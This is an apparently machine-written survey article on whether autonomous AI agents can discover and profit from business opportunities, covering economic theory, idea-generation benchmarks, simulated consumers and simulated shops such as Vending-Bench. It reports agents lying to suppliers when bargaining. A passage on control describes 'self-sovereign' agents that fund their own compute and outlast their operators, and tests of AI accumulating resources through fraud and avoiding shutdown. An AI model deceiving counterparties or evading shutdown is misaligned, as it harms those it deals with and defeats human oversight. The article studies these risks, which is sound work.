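# Can Autonomous AI Agents Discover and Exploit New Economic Opportunities?

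## Background: agents, opportunities and profit

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a bank account, to pursue a goal with little human direction. Since 2023, researchers, companies and hobbyists have given such agents money and told them to make more of it. Some agents run businesses in simulations, where software simulates the customers, suppliers and market. Others trade, sell their work, or run real shops. Results differ greatly between these settings. The leading models of 2026 multiply their capital in some simulations. But when three of them started a total of fifteen companies with real money in a 77-hour test, all fifteen lost money.

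Most tests of AI use questions with known answers. Making a profit is an open-ended goal with no prescribed method or single correct answer, and the score is a sum of money. This score is easy to read but can be hard to interpret, because a profit can come from skill, luck, a simulation that makes profit too easy, or human help behind the scenes.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. In a late 2023 call for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) defined an agent as a model combined with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, gives it the results and stores the history. Developers call this program the scaffold.

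Suppose an agent's goal is to sell phone stands. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of the tools it may use and the record of everything so far. The model replies with a request, such as to email a supplier for the price of 50 units. The scaffold sends the email, adds the supplier's answer to the record and calls the model again, which may then place an order, negotiate or contact someone else. The loop runs until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time or money. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold has to cut or summarise older parts of a long record, and many scaffolds also give the model a file for notes. The agent can lose track of a promise it made to a customer weeks earlier if neither the shortened record nor the notes include it.

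Long tasks are harder than short ones because each extra step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the whole task, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never. This calculation underestimates agents in that they often notice and repair their mistakes, but it is also too optimistic because it treats mistakes as independent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, point out that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small inaccuracy near the start can spread through everything that follows. For example, an agent that miscounts its stock on Monday may order the wrong quantity on Thursday and then cut its prices to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

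Business makes this worse because money spent on bad stock can't be recovered, and the consequences of a decision, such as a refund, a bad review or a product nobody reorders, may arrive weeks later. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) accordingly describes Vending-Bench, the company's simulated vending business, as a test of both long-term coherence and management.

### What counts as an opportunity

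An opportunity is a chance to sell something for more than it costs to provide, which others have not yet fully taken. Economists have two classic explanations for why such chances remain.

Israel Kirzner argues that profit opportunities exist because people make mistakes. *The General Market Process* (Kirzner 2011) describes the simplest case, in which the same product sells at more than one price because some buyers do not know that they could pay less elsewhere. An entrepreneur who notices this can buy at the low price and sell at the higher one. The entrepreneur need not invent or produce anything, and the trading tends to close the gap. *Creativity and/or Alertness* (Kirzner 1999) extends the idea to production. Someone who buys materials and labour today and sells a product next year exploits a gap between the present price of the inputs and the future price of the output. Seeing that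 gap takes boldness and imagination because the future price does not exist yet, but Kirzner still considers the gap the essential element.

Joseph Schumpeter held that an opportunity does not exist until someone creates it. *The Theory of Economic Development* (Schumpeter, 1934) describes the entrepreneur as a person who carries out a "new combination" of existing resources, and lists five kinds: a new good or a new quality of good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, and a new organisation of an industry. *The Essential Joseph Schumpeter* (Sobel and Clemens, 2022) gives the example of Hawaiian pizza. Sam Panopoulos, who is usually credited with inventing it, first made one in a restaurant in Ontario in 1962.

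Schumpeter's example is a textile industry that weaves only by hand, until someone starts a business with power looms that each let one worker make six times as much cloth in a day. The new business earns a surplus on three conditions. The larger output must bring in more than the smaller one did, even if the price of cloth falls. The loom must cost less per day than the wages of the five weavers it replaces, after allowing for any fall in the price. And the surplus must survive any rise in wages and rents that the new business causes by its own demand. If these conditions hold, the founder makes a profit, but then imitators arrive, output grows, and the price falls until it only covers costs again. Opportunities are therefore temporary, and those who copy them late gain little.

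The two accounts suit different tests. A researcher can plant a price gap in a simulation, such as a supplier who charges half what the others do, and check whether the agent finds it. A new combination is hard to test this way, because simulated customers can respond to a new product only by following rules written before the product existed or by using another model's guess at what people would want.

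Kirzner (1997) also distinguishes discovery from deliberate search in *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process*. In discovery, an alert entrepreneur notices a profit opportunity that nobody had suspected. An agent told to make money is searching from its first step, so on a strict reading it may never discover anything. A looser definition is more useful for measurement. Under this definition, an agent discovers an opportunity if it finds one that nobody pointed out to it, even if someone told it to look.

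Exploitation here means turning an opportunity into income, with no suggestion of wrongdoing. Some economists think it deserves more attention than discovery. *Alertness, Action, and the Antecedents of Entrepreneurship*, a critique of Kirzner, argues that entrepreneurship is better understood as action, bound up with owning resources, than as discovery. Many people notice that a street lacks a good bakery but do not open one.

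Carrying out specified work is different from discovering an opportunity. An agent that writes a program to a client's description may do it very well, but the client found the need and will keep most of the gain. Similarly, in Schumpeter's example, people who build looms to order receive only the cost of the looms, while the profit goes to whoever introduces them into the industry. Schumpeter also does not count a manager who only runs an established business as an entrepreneur. By that standard, an agent that keeps a vending machine stocked and sensibly priced shows valuable management skill but gives little evidence about whether it could have thought of the business.

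### From a need to a profit

A business that starts from nothing has to notice a need, test whether people will pay to have it met, make or source the product, reach customers, operate from day to day, and reinvest what it earns. These steps require different abilities. Noticing a need is mostly research and judgement. People who call an idea attractive often do not buy, so testing demand means spending a little money to avoid losing a lot, for example by advertising a product before ordering a thousand units. Operating means setting prices, managing deliveries, handling refunds and keeping accurate records. Reinvesting means choosing whether to do more of the same, try something new, or stop.

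An agent can do well at every step but one and still earn nothing, as when it builds an excellent product that nobody hears of. A good score on a test of one step is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do on the whole chain, and a loss does not show which step failed.

The measure of the whole is profit:

**Profit = revenue − cost of goods − selling costs − cost of tools − inference cost**

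Selling costs include advertising and marketplace fees. Tool costs include software, web hosting, rented servers and payment charges. Inference cost is the cost of running the model, which providers usually charge for by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Qu and colleagues also count the cost of failed attempts and retries, which is easy to forget.

For example, an agent might sell 50 phone stands at $30 each, for revenue of $1,500. The stands cost $14 each with delivery, or $700 in all. Advertising costs $0.40 per click, and the conversion rate, the share of people who click and then buy, is 4%. Each sale therefore takes 25 clicks on average and costs $10 in advertising, or $500 for all 50 sales. Tools cost $60 and inference costs $300, so the agent loses $60. Leaving out inference would show a profit of $240 instead. If the conversion rate were 5%, advertising for the same 50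 sales would cost only $400, and the agent would make a profit of $40 after all costs.

Inference cost is roughly the agent's equivalent of a shopkeeper's wage. Schumpeter insists that an owner's costs include a proper wage for the owner's own labour and a premium for risk. If a researcher spends ten hours opening accounts and approving purchases for an agent, those hours are also a cost of the business, whoever pays for them. The risk falls on whoever put up the money, so an agent that trades with a researcher's capital risks none of its own.

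### Where the question came from

The experiment that made the idea popular began on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Jackson Greathouse Fall, a designer and writer, told the model that it was HustleGPT, an "entrepreneurial AI" with $100. According to *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023), the goal was to turn the $100 into as much money as possible in the shortest time, without doing anything illegal or any manual labour. Fall promised to do everything the model said. HustleGPT was hardly an agent in the sense used here, because Fall did the work that a scaffold and tools would do.

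GPT-4 proposed an affiliate marketing site for eco-friendly products, which would earn a commission when readers bought through its links. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* lists the first outlays as $8.16 for a domain name, $29 for hosting and $40 for advertisements. After four days Fall claimed to have raised about $7,800 from investors, and by 22 March he claimed $130 in revenue. Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* adds that none of the $130 came from sales, advertisements or affiliate links. Updates slowed, Fall turned to other work in April, and the site never had more than one article and some placeholder text.

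Fall's Twitter following did grow, from under 4,000 to more than 96,000 within weeks. The investment was about eighty times the original stake and, according to The Hustle, probably would not have come without the publicity. HustleGPT is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4's business ability, but fairly good evidence that a story about an AI entrepreneur could attract money in March 2023. Mollman reports that other users soon took up the "HustleGPT challenge". This raises Schumpeter's problem of imitation, because a business idea that anyone can get by pasting the same prompt into the same model is unlikely to stay profitable for long.

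Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed turning the stunt into a test. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he argued that models had nearly passed Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and that a better test would measure what an AI can achieve. The AI would receive $100,000 and have to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human could approve certain points, open the bank account and sign the contracts.

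If the target means growing the stake to $1 million, it requires tenfold growth in six months, or about 47% a month compounded, which few human shopkeepers manage. Suleyman thought such a system might be only two years away and named planning across many nested goals and reliable memory as the main obstacles. He also called for a conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone released one. In January 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, still treated the test as a future milestone. The short version in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) adds the word "legally" and does not mention the retail platform. This omission matters because, without the platform, an agent with no business ability could pass one time in ten by staking everything on a single fair bet that returns ten times the stake.

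Open Philanthropy cited Suleyman's test in its call for proposals as an example of an extremely consequential task. It wanted benchmarks on which high scores would change sceptics' minds and low scores would reassure people who were worried. It also asked for a continuous scale, so that progress would be visible before an agent reached the final threshold. Profit suits that request better than Suleyman's pass mark, because an agent that turns $100,000 into $180,000 has failed the test but still shown some ability to make money.

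In June 2024, one of the resulting grants went to Harmony Intelligence, a small company that tests AI models for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy first announced $469,625 for a public benchmark of agents' ability to make money autonomously. Good Ventures' later entry, *Harmony Intelligence*, lists $54,270, about 12% of that sum, and dates the change to June 2025. The company does not appear to have published the benchmark or any results. In October 2024, *Third-Party Evals*, by its chief executive (Pour, 2024), described a year of work on model autonomy and cybersecurity but did not mention a moneymaking test. By March 2025 the company had raised $3 million for AI cyber defence (Mitchell, 2025, *Harmony raises USD $3 million to boost AI cyber defences*). The grant may well have shrunk because the company's plans changed, but neither the funder nor the company seems to have explained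 the reduction.

### Why people measure it

The question matters partly because of its implications for human work. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether and when agents could replace or outperform people in professions that employ a large share of the workforce, and Suleyman expected job displacement to become serious at about the point where an AI passes the $1 million test. A profitable agent could also displace people without any employer deciding to replace staff. Schumpeter observed that new combinations usually appear in new firms beside the old ones, and that stage-coach owners generally did not build the railways. If agents can start businesses, the first to lose income may be the owners and employees of firms that never adopted AI.

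The other reason is control. At present an agent stops when its operator stops paying for it. Qu and colleagues describe a "self-sovereign agent", which earns money, pays for its own computing and so keeps running after its creator loses interest or disappears. The AI company Anthropic had a related worry. In a passage quoted by Open Philanthropy, it described plans to test whether a model could accumulate resources, for instance through fraud, and survive in the real world while avoiding shutdown.

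The threshold here is far lower than a million dollars. An agent that cleared a few dollars a day after all its costs would not interest an economist counting jobs, but it could pay to keep itself running. Money alone would not make it hard to stop, however. Qu and colleagues note that an agent that merely covers its costs still depends on a particular host or account, and whoever shuts that down can disable the agent however much money it has.

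## Market research and business ideas

Before an agent can sell anything, it has to decide what to sell. An agent with only a web browser might read product reviews and forum complaints, notice that many people dislike propping their phones against a mug, list twenty products that could help, estimate how many people would buy each one and at what price, and pick one. Researchers have tested all of these steps, but usually one at a time and almost always without a sale at the end.

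### From market evidence to ideas

*MBA* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2026) introduces MBA-Bench, the largest test of turning evidence into business ideas. The benchmark starts from images because a scene can contain details that a written description leaves out. Its 2,000 images cover everyday scenes, mobile app screens, crowds, product surfaces with defects, textures and circuit boards.

To build the benchmark, the researchers processed each image in three stages. First, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked out something visible in the image, such as a long queue at a service counter, and turned it into a search query. The search engine DuckDuckGo then returned market evidence, such as existing solutions and waiting-time statistics. Finally, GPT-4o used this evidence to write five ideas for each of three business questions, on cost, technology and user experience. Each idea has a title,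 a description, an implementation plan and an explanation of how it differs from existing solutions. At fifteen ideas per image, the benchmark contains 30,000 samples.

The researchers kept 100 images, 5% of the total, for testing. The model being tested receives the image, a caption, the business question, the search query and the evidence already found, and only has to write the idea. The test therefore doesn't measure whether an agent would have searched for the right thing. Another AI model then scores the idea on six criteria. The researchers used two more criteria, creativity and feasibility, only in training.

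Choi and colleagues also trained two agents from an open model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model first learned to imitate GPT-4o's ideas. It then wrote four ideas at a time, a scoring system ranked them, and training made ideas like the higher-ranked ones more likely. One agent, MBA-b (for "blind"), earned rewards only for creativity and feasibility, while the other, MBA-k (for "known"), also earned them for the test's six criteria.

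| Criterion (scale) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MBA-b | MBA-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (1–4) | 3.99 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.64 | 3.99 |
| Technical validity (1–4) | 3.08 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 3.12 | 3.00 |
| Innovativeness (1–5) | 3.97 | 3.78 | 3.98 | 3.15 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Competitive advantage (1–4) | 3.27 | 3.24 | 3.01 | 2.62 | 3.19 | 3.32 |
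| Validity of need (0–3) | 2.44 | 2.58 | 2.97 | 2.32 | 2.38 | 2.94 |
| Market size (0–3) | 2.10 | 2.16 | 2.35 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 2.75 |

Overall, MBA-k scored 35.8% above a baseline that was given the images and 77.1% above one that was given only captions. For MBA-b, the gains were 25.6% and 63.9%. MBA-k's clearest lead over the much larger commercial models is on market size, but this is also its least credible score, because training can teach a model to write ideas whose markets seem large to a judge, whatever their actual size. The researchers used different judge models for training and testing, which rules out the simplest version of this problem, but both judges apply the same six criteria. MBA-b is the fairer comparison, and its market-size score of 2.20 is close to GPT-5's.

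The training rewards have a similar weakness. The creativity reward measures how novel an idea is compared with five reference ideas from GPT-4o. The feasibility reward combines a fact check against Wikipedia with a "market relevance" score, which measures how closely an idea resembles its nearest neighbours in a library of mobile apps, scientific papers and encyclopaedia entries. An idea can therefore count as relevant because something like it already exists, which makes the score poorly suited to finding gaps in the market. All the results come from a single run, and no human has yet rated the agents' ideas or bought anything based on them.

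### AI ideas against human ideas

An older line of work does use human judges. *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 and students at an elite university to think of a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less, and compared their ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) expanded the comparison into eight studies.

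One study compared 200 product ideas from students in a 2021 course, before chatbots were common, with 200 from GPT-4. GPT-4 produced 100 of its ideas from the students' instructions and the other 100 after seeing six good ideas from earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, on a five-point scale from "definitely would not" to "definitely would". The researchers converted the answers to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% and averaged them. The average purchase likelihood was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for the ideas GPT-4 wrote without examples, and 49.3% for those it wrote after seeing examples. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

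The ranking of the three groups is more informative than the percentages, which are not sales forecasts. A respondent who chooses "might or might not purchase" counts as 50%, so a product that left everybody undecided would score above every group's average. The ranking does not seem to depend on GPT-4's writing style, because student ideas scored about the same after a model had rewritten them in that style.

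Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students', a question the 2023 paper had left open. On a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for students and 0.41 to 0.43 for GPT-4. Data from three other research groups showed the same pattern. This may not matter much to someone who needs only one good product. The student ideas least like any of GPT-4's tended to have lower purchase intent, and the students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were above the median in both novelty and appeal.

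Some later models came close to the students' variety. A pool of ideas from four companies' models was statistically indistinguishable from the students' on this measure, and giving GPT-4o a different random persona each time produced almost as much variety. Asking GPT-4o to make its ideas bolder reduced their variety, because many of the bolder products were scented. The newest models in this comparison date from early 2025, so the remaining gap may have closed since.

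Asking GPT-4o for one idea in each of 100 separate sessions produced the least varied pool of ideas. This is roughly what happens when 100 would-be entrepreneurs type the same request into the same model.

A further problem is that people judge an idea before anyone has tried to carry it out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much this matters for research ideas about language models. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an AI system, and they spent an average of about 100 hours carrying it out. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

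The AI ideas led by 5.4 to 4.6 on a ten-point overall scale before execution but trailed by 3.4 to 4.0 afterwards. The final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is. The study tested research projects rather than businesses, and its AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. But a product also depends on suppliers, delivery costs and refunds, none of which appears in a 70-word description.

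### Simulated consumers

Surveying people about every idea is slow and expensive, so companies have begun to survey language models instead. An agent could run such a survey in minutes. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal et al., 2025) tested the approach on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human respondents in total. Some of its authors work for Colgate-Palmolive.

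For each human respondent, a program tells a model to play a consumer with the same characteristics, such as age, gender, location and income. The program then describes the product concept and asks how likely the consumer would be to buy it. The model replies in its own words, for example that it would probably buy the product because it is easy to use. A second model compares the meaning of the reply with five reference statements, one for each point on a scale from 1 (very unlikely to buy) to 5 (very likely). The program subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

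Suppose the similarities are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58. Subtracting 0.50 from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. Rescaling them to total 100% gives 0, 8, 20, 40 and 32%, so this consumer's average rating is 3.96. The product's purchase intent is the mean of these ratings across all simulated consumers.

The method has models answer in words first because they give poor answers when asked directly for a number. They mostly chose 3, while real respondents mostly chose 4 or 5. On a scale where 1 means the simulated and human answers have the same distribution, direct ratings from GPT-4o scored 0.26, and the method that starts with words scored 0.88.

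The method reached 90% of the attainable correlation with human surveys. The researchers estimated the attainable correlation by repeatedly splitting each human panel in half and checking how well the two halves agreed about which products were more appealing. If the halves correlated at 0.80 and the simulated panel correlated with the humans at 0.72, the score would be 90%. The score does not measure what share of the simulated answers were right.

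Even within personal care, these results call for caution for two reasons. First, Maier and colleagues tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. Second, when they left out the consumers' characteristics, the distribution of answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still matched the human one very well, at 0.91, but the correlation score fell from 92% to 50%. The simulated consumers gave realistically high ratings, but to nearly every product. An entrepreneur who checked only the overall distribution would have trusted a panel that was bad at telling products apart.

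The more serious objection is that toothpaste is an easy case, because the internet is full of people discussing it. Maier and colleagues warn that their method will not produce valid preferences where the training data contain little relevant discussion. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) collects evidence consistent with this concern. In one study of laptops, GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for extra storage and memory were 64–90% of the human figures. For a built-in projector, which hardly any laptop has, its estimate was about three times the human figure. GPT-4o's estimates were similar to the human ones, so better models may reduce the problem. In another study, simulated answers came within about 4 percentage points of the human result on a frequently polled political question, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration.

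Tigre and Souto distinguish errors in who a simulated panel represents from errors in how its members answer. If a panel has too many young city-dwellers, a researcher can give them less weight. But if the simulated city-dwellers are keener on the product than real ones, reweighting does not help, and the researcher needs answers from real customers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes how training a model on human choices within a product category corrects many of its errors about what people would pay, but a new category has no such data. The same paper cites industry tests in which accuracy fell as the target group narrowed, which is a problem for anyone looking for a niche market.

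Purchase intent also has to become a price and an order quantity. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) does this for small treats that people buy for themselves. The simulated answers provide a spending ceiling and a purchase frequency for each respondent. Demand at a given price is the number of monthly purchases by people whose ceiling is at least that high. If a unit costs *c*, the seller chooses the price *p* that maximises

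**(p − c) × demand at price p**

and stocks that demand. When the researchers checked the choices against the answers of 97 people whom they had held back, their method gave the highest estimated profit at unit costs of both 50 and 150 yuan. However, its lead over a rival method was within the range of chance, and the "profit" came from questionnaire answers, with no actual purchases. An agent that already runs a business can learn about demand from its own sales, as agents have to in the simulation Business Arena.

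*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes three uses of synthetic research: exploring hypotheses, standing in for a human sample, and forecasting the response to an unreleased product. Forecasting is the most demanding of these. For an agent, simulated consumers are probably most useful as a cheap way to narrow fifty variations on a familiar product to five.

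### Picking winners

After an agent lists possible business ideas, it has to choose among them. The closest human equivalent is venture capital, in which investors back a few young companies out of many. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models could predict which of 9,000 company founders would succeed, using anonymous profiles. Success meant that the founder's company sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than that amount.

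About 1.9% of comparable founders succeed in the real world, but the researchers raised the share to 9% in VCBench to make the test statistically more stable. This also raises the main measure, precision, which is the share of a model's picks that succeed. Picking at random gives a precision of 9% on VCBench but only 1.9% in reality. The last column below shows each model's estimated real-world precision, assuming it would pick the same fraction of successes, and the same fraction of failures, as it did in the test.

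| Model | Successes found (recall) | Precision on VCBench | Estimated precision at a 1.9% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0% | 59.1% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 53.7% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 29.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% | 12.6% | 2.7% |

GPT-4o had the best combined score, which gave precision more weight than recall. Out of 1,000 typical founders, 19 would succeed. GPT-4o would pick about 41 founders, three of whom would succeed. That compares well with the 5.6% precision that Chen and colleagues give for top venture firms, although those firms can invest only in companies that will accept their money. DeepSeek-V3's higher precision is based on only about 24 correct picks.

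Leaked outcomes are a further problem, because a model that recognises a famous founder does not need to predict whether they will succeed. When only the founders' names were hidden, a model with web search identified 77% of a sample of successful founders. Chen and colleagues cut this to 15% by also removing company names, places and dates and grouping job durations into ranges. The same changes cut the rate for a model without web search from 17% to about 1%, and GPT-4o's precision fell from 45.8% to 29.1%. The researchers suspect that most of the drop in precision came from preventing recognition, though some may reflect the loss of useful detail.

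Similar doubts apply to other tests on past data. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which presents a multi-agent system for evaluating start-ups, warns that its GPT-5-mini baseline may have benefited from knowing how the companies turned out. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes checking for this by asking a model to recall whether a firm's result in some past period was up, down or unknown, and then testing whether the model's forecasts depend on how much it remembers.

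*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether models could predict future crowdfunding results. In late 2025, the researchers chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, where the public pays towards products that do not exist yet. All had launched after the models' training data ended. Each model read anonymous 500-word summaries of the projects and predicted which project in each pair would raise more, judging every pair in both orders. The researchers registered the predictions before the results were known.

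The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the projects with a correlation of 0.74 to the real ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order. Three investors with business-school training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and a ranking built from the judgements of 346 managers scored 0.19. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), but the gap between Gemini and the managers is clear. In a second round with 26 other projects and no human participants, the models' correlations were slightly lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models again did well.

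A few projects raised most of the money, with totals ranging from $10 to $481,926, so an investor or an agent needs to pick out the biggest successes more than to rank the whole list. The managers' five favourites raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's five raised only 50% as much. Several models' picks also raised more than 83% as much.

This is the best evidence that models can judge opportunities, and it is fairly strong. But it only covers choosing among ventures that people had already conceived, designed and presented. Terwiesch and colleagues leave open whether a model can pick the best of its own ideas, which is harder to test because most of those ideas never reach a market. The money raised on Kickstarter is also revenue before costs, so the top-ranked project could still lose money on every unit.

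### What makes an idea an opportunity

In Kirzner's simplest case, a profit exists because some people know something that others don't. An agent that searches the public web and reasons with a widely available model has no obvious information advantage, because its rivals can find the same complaints and get similar suggestions. Csaszar and colleagues expect that if good forecasts become common, the advantage will shift to those who have their own data or can act sooner. A shop's record of customer searches that returned no products, or a supplier's private offer of surplus stock, could be worth more to an agent than many additional ideas.

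Timing also matters, but most of the benchmarks don't account for it. VCBench removes dates to protect anonymity, so a model cannot consider whether a company was too early or too late. In MBA-Bench, firms already selling the product affect an idea's score only if the search results happen to mention them. Kickstarter is the exception, because its backers spent money on what was available at the time.

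Those backers were also paying. Payment is the most direct evidence of demand, and collecting it need not cost much. The phone stand in the earlier example sold for $30, cost $14 and needed advertising at $0.40 per click. Each sale leaves $16 for advertising, so the agent covers its advertising if at least 2.5% of the people who click buy the stand. It could spend $80 on 200 clicks before ordering any stock, and refund any buyers if it decides not to go ahead. If the true rate were 2.5%, the chance of no sales at all would be about 0.6%, so getting none would be a good reason to drop the idea. Five sales would be inconclusive, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The agents that chose their own businesses in the 77-hour test had access to this kind of evidence and still lost money.

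## Running a simulated business

An agent that has picked a good product can still fail by overpaying suppliers, running out of stock or forgetting a delivery. Researchers mostly test how well agents run a business in simulations, where a year can pass in hours and every model faces the same market. In most of these tests, the designers choose the business and the agent only has to run it.

### A vending machine for a year

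Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent has one simulated year to make as much money as it can, and its score is its bank balance at the end. The agent pays $2 a day for the location, and the simulation ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money on day 250.

The agent first searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask about their products and prices. Some quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, and even the honest ones expect to bargain. Deliveries go to a storage room and sometimes arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. The agent then moves products into the machine, sets their prices and collects the cash. Unhappy customers may write at any time to demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000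 to 6,000 messages, so the agent also has tools for notes and reminders.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes how the first version of the test calculated sales. For each product, GPT-4o made up a reference price, the usual daily sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. The program adjusted the usual sales for the agent's price, then for the day of the week, month and weather. It cut sales by up to half if the machine offered too many different products, added random noise, and never sold more than was in stock.

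Bargaining with suppliers can raise an agent's profit far more than fine-tuning prices. Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2.00, usual sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5, and the agent buys it for $1.00. At $2.00 the agent makes $10.00 a day. At $2.20, a 10% increase, sales fall by 15% to 8.5 and the agent makes $10.20. At $2.60 sales fall to 5.5 and it makes only $8.80. No price would earn it more than about $10.21 a day. But if the agent persuaded a supplier to charge 60 cents instead of $1.00, it would make $14.00 a day while still selling at $2.00.

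The first version, from February 2025, had the same $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee but stopped after 2,000 messages, regardless of how many simulated days had passed. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, followed by OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. A person who had never seen the task reached $844 in five hours, but this is a weak baseline because it comes from one attempt covering only 67 simulated days. Net worth included unsold stock at its purchase price, and only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage. The second version counts only money in the bank, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

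The breakdowns in the first version were often out of proportion to their causes. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent thought an order had arrived when it had not, and so failed to stock the machine. A shopkeeper would have fixed this by waiting a day or two, but the agent emailed an executive team that did not exist and then announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept appearing on its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when an agent's memory filled up.

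By late September 2026 the best models earned much more. The table combines the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, which averages five runs per model, with three scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each averaged over six runs. The last column compares each score with $63,000. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make roughly that much in the year.

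| Model | Mean final balance | Spread between runs | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ±$1,074 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | not published | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ±$2,094 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ±$1,181 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | not published | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ±$1,338 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | not published | 15% |

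GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money by 31, which overstates its performance because $500 is a very small stake for a machine that can sell drinks every day for a year. The model made a profit of about $41 a day. The estimated ceiling of $63,000 assumes about $206 a day for most of the year. This estimate is calculated and no one has achieved it, so the true ceiling could be lower or higher.

Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than the spread in either model's results. Newer models do not always earn more, since Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5. The record has still risen steadily, by about $822 a month according to Andon Labs. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though progress in AI has often been faster than linear.

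According to Andon Labs, the top models have two things in common. They use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, whereas models from early 2025 tended to use them less as the year went on, and they get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. They sometimes lie to suppliers when bargaining. None of the scores deducts the cost of inference.

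### A shop with real supply data

Running a vending machine requires fewer decisions than running most businesses. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. The agent starts with $80,000 and trades for 30 simulated days after a set-up period. It chooses from 965 offers for 135 products, all based on real listings on Alibaba.com, the wholesale marketplace whose owner ran the study. Sixty scripted sellers compete with it. The agent has more than 60 tools for research, purchasing, pricing, advertising, permits, loans and customer service, and it can write programs that use them.

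When the agent ends a day, buyers choose among all the sellers, competitors change their prices, shipments move and the program deducts costs. The shop pays $200 a day in overheads, plus 0.5% of the value of its stock. At the end of the simulation, unsold stock counts at 85% of what it cost. An agent that bought and sold nothing would finish with $74,000.

The agent can't see how much demand a product has, but it has three kinds of evidence. The easiest to use is a calendar of festivals. Because the 30 days stand for a whole year, Black Friday and Christmas are only about two days apart. Search data from Google Trends are harder to use, because they lag behind the market and the agent has to work out whether interest is rising or falling. Early signs of market events are the hardest to use, because some are false rumours and the agent has to check them against other evidence.

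These signals are noisy, but an agent that reads them correctly can learn nearly everything it needs. Pan and colleagues wrote a program that estimated demand using only public evidence. Its ranking of products and countries correlated at 0.97 with the simulation's hidden ranking. It found the best country for a product category 93% of the time, compared with 13% for a program without demand evidence.

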